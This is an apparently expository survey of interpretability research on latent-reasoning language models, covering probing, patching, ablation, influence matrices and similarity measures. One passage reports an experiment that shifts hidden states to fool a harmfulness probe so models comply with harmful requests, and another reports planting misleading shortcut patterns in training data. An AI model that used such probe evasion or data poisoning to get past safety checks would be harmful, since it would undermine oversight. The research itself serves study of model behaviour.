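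Two more experiments traced how $s_2$ reaches the answer. In one, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the start-of-thought token, the latent thoughts and the end-of-thought token. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, even though the position could still attend to the question. They then unblocked one of these sources at a time. In the other experiment, they swapped hidden states between problems with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, and counted how often the answer changed to that of the problem the swapped-in state came from.

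| Position | Accuracy when it is the only unblocked source | Answers that changed to the donor's after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-thought token | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent thought 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End-of-thought token | 4% | 0% |

The start-of-thought token scores low in the first experiment because the answer position doesn't read $s_2$ from it directly. It scores high in the second because a change there spreads to the latent thoughts, which the answer position does read. The fifth latent thought shows the reverse pattern. Its copy of $s_2$ is good enough to support 47% accuracy, but swapping it changes almost nothing because the answer position can still read the original value from earlier latent thoughts. So a patch with no effect doesn't prove that a state lacks the value or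 that the model could never use it.

The swaps have the same weakness as the 5, 2, 6 example, because the donor always shares the last input and so its answer equals the predicted one. The experiment on $x_3$ largely fills this gap. Patching clean latent thoughts into a run with a corrupted $x_3$ did not restore the final answer, as it would have if those thoughts had supplied it. The logit lens also decodes 13 itself, not 12. Together, the tests are convincing evidence that CODI forms and uses the written intermediate result on these problems.

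### Longer problems: only the last results remain

With three updates, CODI usually formed both intermediate results. The first became readable early in the latent thoughts and the second near the end-of-thought token. Consistent with this order, patching in clean states repaired a corrupted $x_1$ or $x_2$ mainly at the early latent thoughts, and a corrupted $x_3$ mainly at the end-of-thought token. Some training runs formed only the later result, but most of the random seeds and small architectures that Liang and Pan tried showed the full sequence.

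The sequence broke down with four or more updates. Liang and Pan tested problems with up to 31 updates and looked for every intermediate result at both the input positions and the latent thoughts. They could reliably read only the last result before the answer, sometimes the last two. In one model trained on seven updates, the second-to-last result appeared in early latent thoughts and the last result in later ones. The final input still went directly to the answer position.

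Adding capacity did not make the missing results readable. On problems with 31 updates, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20, layers from 2 to 7, and attention heads from 2 to 8, but they could still read mainly the late results.

Changing the modulus had a much larger effect. In tests of every modulus from 41 to 50, the late results remained readable with most composite numbers. With the prime moduli 41, 43 and 47, even the last intermediate result disappeared from the latent thoughts, and accuracy on long problems fell below 9%.

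### Compressibility

Liang and Pan explain the difference by how much information each update destroys. Multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ maps $\gcd(x, m)$ different states to each result, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 maps ten states to each result. The states 3, 8, 13, ..., 48 all lead to 31 after the update, and nothing later in the problem depends on which of them came before, so a model can lose that distinction without affecting its answer. With a prime modulus, no input shares a factor with the modulus, so every update keeps all the states distinct.

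If $u$ is the probability that an input merges no states, the expected number of non-merging updates at the end of a problem with $T$ inputs is approximately

$$E[L] = u + u^2 + \cdots + u^T$$

For modulus 50, 20 of the 49 possible inputs merge no states, so $u$ is about 0.41 and the sum is about 0.7. For a prime modulus, $u$ is 1 and the non-merging stretch covers the whole problem. Liang and Pan conclude that with a composite modulus, a model often needs only a compressed summary of the early inputs and the last few updates.

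A single merge usually leaves a lot to remember, however. Of the 29 inputs that merge states modulo 50, 20 merge them only in pairs, and a second even input merges no more than the first did. The earlier state drops out completely only when the product of the later multipliers is divisible by the modulus. The average number of updates this takes can be calculated for each modulus, and it tracks the accuracies that Liang and Pan report for models trained on problems with up to 32 inputs:

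| Modulus | Average updates until the earlier state drops out | CODI | Answers directly | Writes its steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0 | 91.1% | 45.6% | 100% |
| 45 | 7.8 | 67.1% | 39.9% | 100% |
| 42 | 9.1 | 66.4% | 35.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 10.4 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 100% |
| 44 | 14.8 | 34.2% | 18.4% | 97.3% |
| 49 | 16.0 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 100% |
| 46 | 45.1 | 16.7% | 5.9% | 93.6% |
| 41 | Never | 8.7% | 5.4% | 100% |
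| 43 | Never | 8.6% | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| 47 | Never | 8.3% | 2.1% | 90.9% |

CODI's accuracy falls with every increase in the time the earlier state takes to drop out. This supports the compressibility account more strongly than the split between prime and composite moduli does. It also explains why CODI does so badly with 46. Although 46 is composite, only the input 23 can erase the remainder modulo 23, so the task is nearly as hard as one with a prime modulus. The model that answers directly shows the same trend, so compressibility seems to matter for hidden computation in general. The model that writes its steps shows no clear trend, although it did poorly with 43 for unknown reasons.

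These accuracy figures don't show how the model computes the late results that remain readable. CODI might track a compressed state through the whole problem, or it might work mainly from the last few inputs. An investigator could distinguish these possibilities by testing only on inputs that share no factor with 50, such as 3, 7 and 9. On such problems the earlier state always affects the answer, so a model that ignored the early inputs should do very badly.

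### The finite-state test

To check that the effect doesn't depend on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan designed a task with 50 states and eight fixed operations. Each operation is a table that gives the next state for every current state. Some tables are one-to-one and keep all 50 states distinct, while others merge states. Changing the share of one-to-one tables changes how compressible the task is, without involving prime numbers or common factors.

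The results broadly matched those from arithmetic. On problems with two or three operations, CODI formed the intermediate states, and patching confirmed that it used them. On problems with seven or nine operations, only the last intermediate state was readable if some tables merged states, and none was if all the tables were one-to-one.

On problems with five operations, CODI formed the full sequence of intermediate results when every table merged states, only the late results when 20% to 80% of the tables were one-to-one, and no readable sequence when all of them were. Compressibility therefore doesn't simply cause CODI to skip steps, since it formed the most complete sequence on the most compressible problems. Liang and Pan interpret this as a trade-off between task difficulty and model capacity, in which CODI follows every step when the task is easy enough, forms only the late results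 when it is harder but still compressible, and otherwise fails.

That interpretation fits the data, but it is looser than the original account because it doesn't predict where each change will happen. The limits also differ between the tasks. With modulus 41, CODI failed to form a reliable intermediate result even on problems with two updates, whereas it handled four one-to-one operations in the finite-state task. Long-range memory can't be the main difficulty with only two updates. One likely reason for the difference is that the model has to learn 40 different multiplications for modulus 41 but only eight operations for the finite-state task.

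### Which part of the training matters

Liang and Pan also removed parts of CODI's training loss in stages, using problems with 31 updates. When they removed only the distillation loss, the last intermediate result was still readable in the latent thoughts, and the final input still went directly to the answer position. When they also removed the teacher loss, which trains the model to write its steps, the latent thoughts no longer reliably encoded the late results.

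The teacher loss therefore appears to cause the pattern, probably because teacher and student share weights, and learning to write intermediate results trains those weights to represent them. Distillation still matters for performance, since CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply without it. The experiment covers only the partial pattern on long problems, so it doesn't establish what produces the complete sequence on short ones.

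Intermediate results can also appear without any training on written steps. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer model only to answer directly, and on problems with five updates it formed the whole sequence of intermediate results. Each result was readable at the position of the next input. A similar model with five layers showed little or no trace of the sequence. A latent reasoner's resemblance to the written solution may therefore come partly from the task itself, and small changes in architecture can remove that resemblance.

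### Word problems: two values in two latent thoughts

The modulo-50 models are tiny, but another research group found related results in a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 more people. The written solution computes 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24.

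The logit lens showed 8 at the third of six latent vectors and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions even when the model's final answer was wrong. Some of its errors therefore seem to occur after it forms the right intermediate results. The final answer did not appear in the latent vectors, which makes sense because CODI's training removes the last written step.

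The team then replaced individual latent vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values, but replacing the third or fifth vector clearly lowered it when the values differed. Both replacements disturb the model in a similar way, so the drop must come mainly from the changed values.

Neither replacement had any effect at the other positions. The vectors there might support calculation in a way that is the same for every problem, or the model might not need them. Even random vectors did no harm after the fifth position, so the model apparently stopped using its latent thoughts once it had used the second value.

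In a test similar to an interchange intervention, the team also replaced the fifth vector with one that represented a chosen second value and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from that value. The model gave that answer much more often than it did without a patch or with a random vector, but still in a minority of cases. The numbers in the question still implied the original answer, and the model could partly work out the solution from them.

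To test how much the latent vectors could do without the numbers in the question, the researchers averaged those numbers away. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Latent vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors averaged over problems with different values did not help at all. The two stored values therefore account for almost everything useful that the latent vectors supplied in this test, but the model normally relies on the question as well.

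These results agree with *Scratchpad Thinking* that CODI stores numbers in alternate latent thoughts. That study places storage at even-numbered steps rather than in the third and fifth vectors, but the difference may only reflect whether the count starts at zero. Both studies used problems with a regular structure, which makes a regular pattern easier to find. Aswal and colleagues did not find the alternation in their own Llama version, so the alternation may depend on the training run or the problems.

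### What a missing intermediate result proves

A probe may fail because it is too weak, as the linear probes were on the recall questions in the Goodfire experiments. Its failure therefore doesn't establish that a hidden state lacks a value or holds it in an unusable form, though Belinkov notes that investigators often interpret it that way.

Too little data can also weaken a probe. Liang and Pan started from about 5,000 test problems and trained their probes only on problems that the model had answered correctly. With modulus 41, CODI's overall accuracy of 8.7% would leave about 430 problems. Training would use 64% of these, or roughly 280, which is about seven for each of the 41 possible values. The evidence that intermediate results vanish with prime moduli therefore rests mostly on the logit lens, which needs no training data. The lens did find the results when the same kind of model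 used a composite modulus, so the model may store them in a different format when the modulus is prime, but this is not especially likely.

The model gets over 90% of its answers wrong, so the missing intermediate results show that training failed, not that the model solves problems by a hidden shortcut instead of the written steps.

The value may also be somewhere the investigator hasn't looked. The three-layer direct-answer model kept its results at the input positions, where a search limited to latent thoughts would have missed them. Aswal and colleagues trained one of their Llama models with a variant of Coconut that used a shuffled curriculum. The logit lens showed essentially no intermediate results in this model's latent thoughts. Yet the model scored 51.7% on arithmetic, and nearly as much without its latent thoughts, so any intermediate results it formed were probably elsewhere.

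Patching has the same difficulty when a value is spread over several positions. Aswal and colleagues gave CODI a corrupted question and restored its latent thoughts from the clean run. On arithmetic, restoring any one of them had a small effect, whereas restoring all six brought the model's output much closer to that of the clean run. Patching only single positions would have underestimated the latent thoughts' influence.

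Finally, a model can form intermediate results that differ from the written ones. On a problem with 31 updates, it could combine neighboring updates in parallel, as in Xu and Sato's analysis. Probes for the running values $s_2, s_3, \ldots$ could then fail at most positions even though the model had skipped no updates. Liang and Pan probed for the inputs, the running values and the answer, so their probes would not have identified combined updates directly.

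A failed search is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on the explicit counterpart, and if the latent reasoner is accurate on problems where compressed information would not be enough. Even then, it is mainly evidence that the model does not follow the written route. To show that the model follows another route, an investigator has to find that route's own intermediate results and intervene on them. On the problem 3, 4, 6, the investigator would have to locate 24 and 7, replace them with the 12 and 7 from the problem 5, 2, 6, and get the answer 43.

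## Whether the hidden steps are needed and how they depend on one another

Probing and patching test for particular values, such as 13, inside a latent reasoner. A broader test is to remove or alter the latent thoughts. If a latent reasoner computes the steps of a written solution in its latent thoughts, its answer should depend on those thoughts, and each thought should depend on the earlier ones whose results it uses.

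### Answering without latent thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent thoughts, on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. They cut the hidden reasoning short by inserting the end-of-thought token after zero to five latent thoughts, and noted when the model's answer stopped changing. For models that reason in text, they removed whole written steps instead.

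On GSM8K with GPT-2, Coconut's answer settled after an average of 69% of its latent thoughts and CODI's after 54%, while the text model needed 99% of its written steps. On the logic puzzles ProsQA and PrOntoQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI settled after 4% or less, so they nearly always gave their final answer with no latent thoughts. The text model needed 98% of its steps on ProsQA and 47% on PrOntoQA.

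Aswal and colleagues found the same split when they removed all the latent thoughts and measured accuracy. The control was again their model that used learned tokens instead of latent thoughts.

| Model | ProsQA, with and without latent thoughts | GSM8K, with and without latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Control, GPT-2 | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
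| Coconut, Llama | 99.6%, 99.6% | 33.2%, 12.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 99.8%, 99.8% | 44.6%, 23.5% |
| Control, Llama | 99.8%, 99.8% | 26.8%, 3.9% |

The drops on GSM8K probably overstate what the latent thoughts contribute. Without them, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues reported for GPT-2 trained to answer directly. A model that has always had latent thoughts before its answer may do badly without them just because it has never had to answer that way. The Llama control lost 22.9 points, slightly more than Coconut's 21.1, even though the inputs at its extra positions are the same for every problem. So a large drop shows that a model relies on the extra positions, but not that it reasons through the feedback loop.

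Removing the latent thoughts from a Coconut variant on GPT-2 with a shuffled curriculum raised its GSM8K score from 30.8% to 39.1%. Its training kept mixing in other stages of the curriculum, so the model may have gone back to writing out its steps. That would explain why its score came close to the text model's 41.9%.

A fairer comparison uses models that have also learned to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to work in three modes: answering directly, using latent thoughts, or writing out the steps. On the logic puzzles, the latent mode scored within 0.4 percentage points of the direct mode. The high scores of latent reasoners on these puzzles therefore seem to come from training on written solutions rather than from computation in the latent thoughts. An earlier result from Hao and colleagues had suggested this. Replacing Coconut's latent thoughts with learned tokens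 lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6% on ProsQA, but from 34.1% to 24.1% on GSM8K.

Latent thoughts also helped the three-mode models surprisingly little on GSM8K. The latent mode scored higher than the direct mode by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, but lower by 0.3 and 2.4 points in the other two models. These results may understate how much latent thoughts can help, because the latent mode also fell further behind written reasoning than it did in separate models. For CODI on Llama, that gap grew from 3.4 points to 19.9. Learning three modes at once may have left the latent mode poorly trained.

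Extra latent thoughts don't seem to help either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy on grade-school math stayed between 31.3% and 33.5% with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 latent thoughts.

### Recovering whole solutions

On GSM8K, where the latent thoughts matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover complete written solutions from them. They applied the logit lens to each latent thought, kept its ten most likely tokens, and searched backward from the answer. For a problem with the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, they started at 70, looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then looked for 10 and 3 before the 30 and 5 and 8 before the 40.

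When Coconut on GPT-2 answered a problem correctly, the search found a complete valid solution 65% of the time. For CODI on GPT-2, the rate was only 8%, because CODI's latent thoughts rarely contain numbers copied from the question. When the search could take those numbers from the question itself, the rates rose to 93% and 71%. Across all four models, the rates ranged from 65% to 93% for correct answers and from 24% to 36% for incorrect ones. A control search for solutions to five other problems of the same length found at least one of them no more than 8% of the time.

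This control is rather easy to beat, because solutions to other problems involve unrelated numbers. A harder control would combine numbers from the same question incorrectly. Once the search can use numbers from the question, a two-step solution also requires only one intermediate result. The success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, although only 13 problems had five steps.

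A second method, which needs no known solution, is to guess which calculation a latent thought represents, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes as that calculation predicts. Using three such checks per step, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a full chain of calculations that passed every check for 67% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, or 93% if each step had to pass only one check. They describe their evidence as correlational. Changing the question shows that the decoded value depends on the inputs, but the model might compute its answer from those inputs without using that value.

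Sometimes the recovered solution differs from the written one. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution computes 36, then 36 + 40 = 76, then 36 + 10 = 46, and then 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's latent thoughts showed 36, 46 and 122, but no sign of 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model added all three numbers in one step. Probing for 76 would have suggested that an intermediate result was missing, although the model appears to have followed a valid solution.

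### Perturbing and exchanging steps

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, compared how strongly written steps and latent thoughts affect what a model says. They fine-tuned four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters on PrOntoQA, giving the Coconut versions five latent thoughts. In one experiment they trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then shifted hidden states just far enough to make a harmful request look harmless to the probe. If $e$ is the hidden state, $P$ the probe's estimate that the request is harmful and $P_0$ a low threshold, they solved

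$$\min_{\epsilon,\, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \|v\| = 1$$

where $v$ is the direction of the shift and $\epsilon$ its size. Shifting the written steps made the models comply with harmful requests in 50% and 58% of cases for the two Llama models, and in about 12% for the other two. Shifting the latent thoughts worked in at most 10% of cases for any model, and never for two of them.

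They also exchanged the reasoning between different questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy before and after, written steps | Accuracy before and after, latent thoughts | Answers changed, written steps | Answers changed, latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
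| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent thoughts are placeholders. This fairly describes these models on these tasks, but the setup made that result likely. PrOntoQA is one of the tasks on which latent reasoners hardly use their latent thoughts, and the models were not trained to use them for MMLU or for harmful requests. The comparison also favors written steps. A written explanation of a multiple-choice question usually states or implies an answer, so a model that receives another question's explanation may copy the wrong letter. A written chain also generally has many more than five tokens to perturb.

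The latent thoughts still had some effect. Swapping them changed 17.9% of Llama 3's answers but barely changed its accuracy, so about as many answers must have become correct as became wrong.

### Shortcuts in the training data

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues planted misleading patterns in Coconut's training data. They first made C the correct answer to about 75% of the MMLU training questions. When the resulting model answered incorrectly on a balanced test set, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after ordinary training.

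They then used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and trained a model on questions accompanied by passages that hinted at the correct answer without stating it. This model scored nearly 100% when a test passage hinted at the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

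These results show that Coconut readily learns shortcuts, but they don't show that latent reasoning is the cause, because the experiment didn't include a text model trained on the same altered data. The closest thing to a control is the first round of training, when the model still wrote all its steps. After that round, the misleading passages made about 20% of answers wrong in the intended way. From the second round, when latent thoughts appeared, the figure was nearly 100%. But the model had also seen the altered data twice by then, and a text model might have learned the pattern just as quickly.

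### Removing one latent thought

Removing all the latent thoughts at once can't show which ones matter. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaced one latent thought at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. The models were Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen, each with six latent thoughts.

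On GSM8K, zeroing one thought changed about 10% to 20% of answers for several models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on the thought's position and often peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

Some of the difference between the tasks may come from the answer format. The count includes every changed answer, even a change from one wrong answer to another. An arithmetic problem has many wrong answers that an uncertain model could give, while a multiple-choice question has only four.

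The model never receives a vector of zeros in training, so a changed answer could result from the unfamiliar input instead of a missing intermediate result. To check this, the team tried five other replacements on CODI's Llama version, including the average latent thought and several kinds of random noise. The same thoughts remained the most important, although weaker replacements changed fewer answers. So the relative importance of the thoughts seems fairly reliable, but the percentage of answers that change depends on the replacement.

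Zeroing can also make a thought look less important than it is, because it doesn't change the lower layers at the position that produced the thought. Later positions can still attend to those layers and use any intermediate result they contain.

The same team also stopped the models after each latent thought and recorded when the answer was first correct. On CommonsenseQA, most of the problems that a model ever solved were solved within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K several models kept solving new problems up to the sixth. The number of solved problems can't fall, because a problem still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. Independent random guesses at six stopping points on a five-option question would be right at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74$. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stopping rule avoids this problem by requiring the answer to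 stay the same from then on.

### The influence matrix

To find out how latent thoughts affect one another, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* combines zeroing with early stopping. For an earlier step $t$ and a later step $s$, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally, stop after step $s$, and feed in the correct answer one token at a time. Record the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token.
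2. Repeat the run with step $t$ set to zero, and record the probabilities again after step $s$.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, then average over the answer's tokens and over all problems.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $p^{(s)}$ is the normal distribution after step $s$, $p^{(s)}_{t}$ is the distribution with step $t$ set to zero, and the correct answer has $L$ tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_L$, then

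$$W_{t,s} = \text{average over problems of} \; \frac{1}{L} \sum_{u=1}^{L} \text{KL}\left( p^{(s)}(\cdot \mid a_{<u}) \,\Big\|\, p^{(s)}_{t}(\cdot \mid a_{<u}) \right)$$

With six steps there are 15 pairs, which together make up the influence matrix. Two numbers summarize it. Locality is the share of all influence that falls on the next step, and span is the average number of steps between the altered step and the step where the effect appears.

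For comparison, the researchers trained text models on written solutions, divided each model's reasoning into at most six segments, and used the hidden state at each segment's last token to represent that step. On GSM8K, locality was at least 0.6 for every text model, and the strongest influences mostly ran from one step to the next. The latent reasoners had lower locality and longer spans, and much more of their influence was at the last two steps. In Coconut, an early thought often had its strongest effect on the final one. CODI showed fewer of these long jumps and varied more between models. The researchers conclude that written reasoning is close to a chain, while latent reasoning often skips steps.

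### Whether the matrix can tell a chain from a skip

The matrix measures the total effect of one step on a later readout, including any effect that passes through the steps between them. This makes a skip hard to identify. Suppose a latent reasoner follows a perfect chain, in which each thought depends only on the one before it, and the answer becomes readable only after the sixth thought. Removing any earlier thought ruins the answer, but the damage is visible only at the last readout. If the damage is always equally large, the matrix has five equal entries, all in the column for step six:

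| Pattern of influence among six steps | Locality | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Effects appear only at the next step | 1 | 1 |
| Effects are the same for all 15 pairs | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Perfect chain, with the answer readable only at step six | 0.20 | 3 |

A perfect chain can produce long jumps to the final step, similar to those in Coconut. The matrix reflects both when the answer becomes readable and how the thoughts depend on one another.

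Written reasoning can also look like a chain for a misleading reason. If an experiment disturbs the hidden state at the end of "5 × 8 = 40" but leaves the text in place, the model can still read the 40 in later steps, so the disturbance may affect the next step and then fade. In an ordinary transformer, later positions don't attend to last-layer states, so changing one of those states alone can affect them only through the choice of the next token. High locality may therefore mean that text models recover quickly from a disturbance.

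Splitting a solution into fewer steps also makes it look more like a chain. A solution with $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of steps, of which $n-1$ are neighbors, so evenly spread influence would give a locality of $2/n$. That is 0.33 for the latent reasoners, which always have six thoughts, and 0.67 for a solution with three written steps, which is above the 0.6 that the text models reached. Most GSM8K solutions are short. Among the problems that Coconut answered correctly in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 experiments, about four in five had two or three steps. How much short solutions raise the text models' locality depends on how the averages treat the missing steps.

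If hidden reasoning faithfully copies a written solution, a step should sometimes influence a later one without acting through the steps between them. In the solution 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, the third step needs the result of the first, but the second does not. In a latent reasoner that followed this solution exactly, the first step would therefore directly influence the third. Hidden steps should be compared with the pattern of dependence in each written solution, which may not be a chain.

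An investigator could test for a real skip by setting the second latent thought to zero while holding the hidden states of the third, fourth and fifth at their original values. If the readout after the sixth thought still changed, the second thought would have to affect it directly. Liang and Pan's experiments with blocked attention come closer to this test, since the answer position in their small CODI model read $s_2$ directly from early latent thoughts. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the influence-matrix comparison with such a control.

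### Whether several possibilities stay open

A latent thought could differ from a written step by keeping several possibilities open at once. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* looks for this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers ran each model several times with random sampling and kept the questions that it sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". After each latent thought, they estimated the support for each answer and computed

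$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\right)$$

This superposition score is 0.5 if both answers have equal support and 0 if one has all of it. The researchers estimated the support in two ways. When they used the model's probabilities for the answer text, the score was low from the first latent thought on, so the output already strongly favored one answer. When they applied a probe to the latent thoughts, the score was much higher and didn't clearly fall until the last one. They infer that a model's output leans toward an answer before its internal state has settled on one.

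But a high superposition score may only mean that the probe can't distinguish the answers. A probe that has learned nothing useful gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which produces the highest possible score. The late fall in the score could then mark the point where the probe can first read the answer, not the point where the model drops an alternative. The method has another problem if the probe has to predict which answer a particular run will give. Standard Coconut and CODI compute their latent thoughts without randomness, and sampling affects only the tokens they write. Unless the experiment added noise, runs on the same question had identical latent thoughts whether they ended in "yes" or "no", and no probe could have distinguished them.

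The graph-search experiments offer better evidence because they specify which possibilities a latent thought should contain. Zhu and Hao trained a small two-layer model from scratch on a version of ProsQA and measured how strongly each latent thought pointed toward the embeddings of different nodes. They did this by taking dot products, which here average three training runs:

| Nodes | First latent thought | Fourth latent thought |
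|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| At the current edge of the search | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| On the best path to the answer | 6.6 | 9.3 |

The first thought represents the whole edge of the search almost as strongly as the best path. By the fourth, the best path is about four times as strong. This is consistent with a search that explores several branches and gradually narrows them down.

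Models that start from pretrained weights seem less likely to search in parallel. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch for latent reasoning. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it found parallel search only in the models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned GPT-2 model still reached 99% accuracy on ProsQA, so it evidently didn't need parallel search. The GPT-2 results come from a single training run.

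Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first latent thought on ProsQA spreads its probability over a few candidate nodes, and that the second concentrates on fewer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top-ranked candidate was already the model's final answer. The narrowing may therefore show the model becoming more confident in an answer it had from the start. Aswal and colleagues found the same narrowing in their control without a feedback loop. In a Coconut variant on GPT-2 that kept the loop but shuffled the curriculum, the pattern reversed. The curriculum thus seems to produce the pattern, whether or not the model feeds its thoughts back.

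### Why some studies find latent thoughts idle

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of tasks. On the logic puzzles, a fine-tuned model can work out the answer while it reads the question, so its latent thoughts contribute little. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 models' latent thoughts barely changed from one to the next. Aswal and colleagues found that copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted formula, except in the variant with the shuffled curriculum. On arithmetic, the latent thoughts of GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI kept changing, and removing them substantially reduced performance.

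The kind of intervention also matters, because a model can respond to changes in a latent thought that it doesn't need. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent thought to which the model's training loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions had no effect on ProsQA accuracy, but greatly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. They conclude that latent thoughts influence answers to varying degrees, and that asking only whether a model uses them is too crude. The ProsQA amplification result needs some caution, since they multiplied the sensitive component by as much as 100, which may have pushed the model into states it never normally reaches.

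*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that zeroing a latent thought changed fewer answers in larger models. This may be because larger models can do more arithmetic while reading the question. Coconut's training also seems to help larger models less. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K was 35.7% with Coconut and 30.1% when answering directly, a much smaller gain than with GPT-2.

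Swapping latent thoughts between problems, as Zhang and colleagues did, is also a milder test than replacing them with zeros. A latent thought from another problem is still the kind of input the model normally receives, so the model may be able to override it using the question, whereas a vector of zeros can disrupt the model. Removing all the latent thoughts from the larger models, and comparing those models with versions trained to answer directly, would show whether they need latent thoughts for arithmetic at all.

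## Calibrating the measures on models whose reasoning is known

A CKA score of 0.7, or a stitch that keeps 90% of the receiver's accuracy, has no fixed meaning. To interpret it, an investigator must apply the same measure to models whose similarities and differences are already known, and check that it distinguishes them. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that researchers usually have nothing external to compare a score with, so they can only judge one measure against another. The paper uses the acoustic arrangement of vowels as its reference, because signal processing can recover it from recordings without the models under study. For reasoning, investigators can use arithmetic problems with known intermediate results, or models they have trained to use a shortcut.

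### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a similarity measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that alter what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the hidden states they account for.

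The specificity test compared pairs of 12-layer BERT text models that differed only in their pretraining seed. PWCCA failed because it put layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, putting the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same network. With Procrustes distance, the two matching layers were closer only when the layers compared within a network were four or five apart.

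The sensitivity test deleted principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random seeds. A probe that classified the sentiment of sentences showed how much useful information remained. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

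| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain why CKA is so insensitive here. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If we compare a set of hidden states with a copy that keeps only some of these directions, and scale both to the same overall size, then

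$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Procrustes}^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i}}$$

Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the variance and ten others account for 1% each. Deleting all ten lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.9994, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.10, out of a maximum of 2. An intermediate result stored in those ten directions could disappear with almost no effect on CKA.

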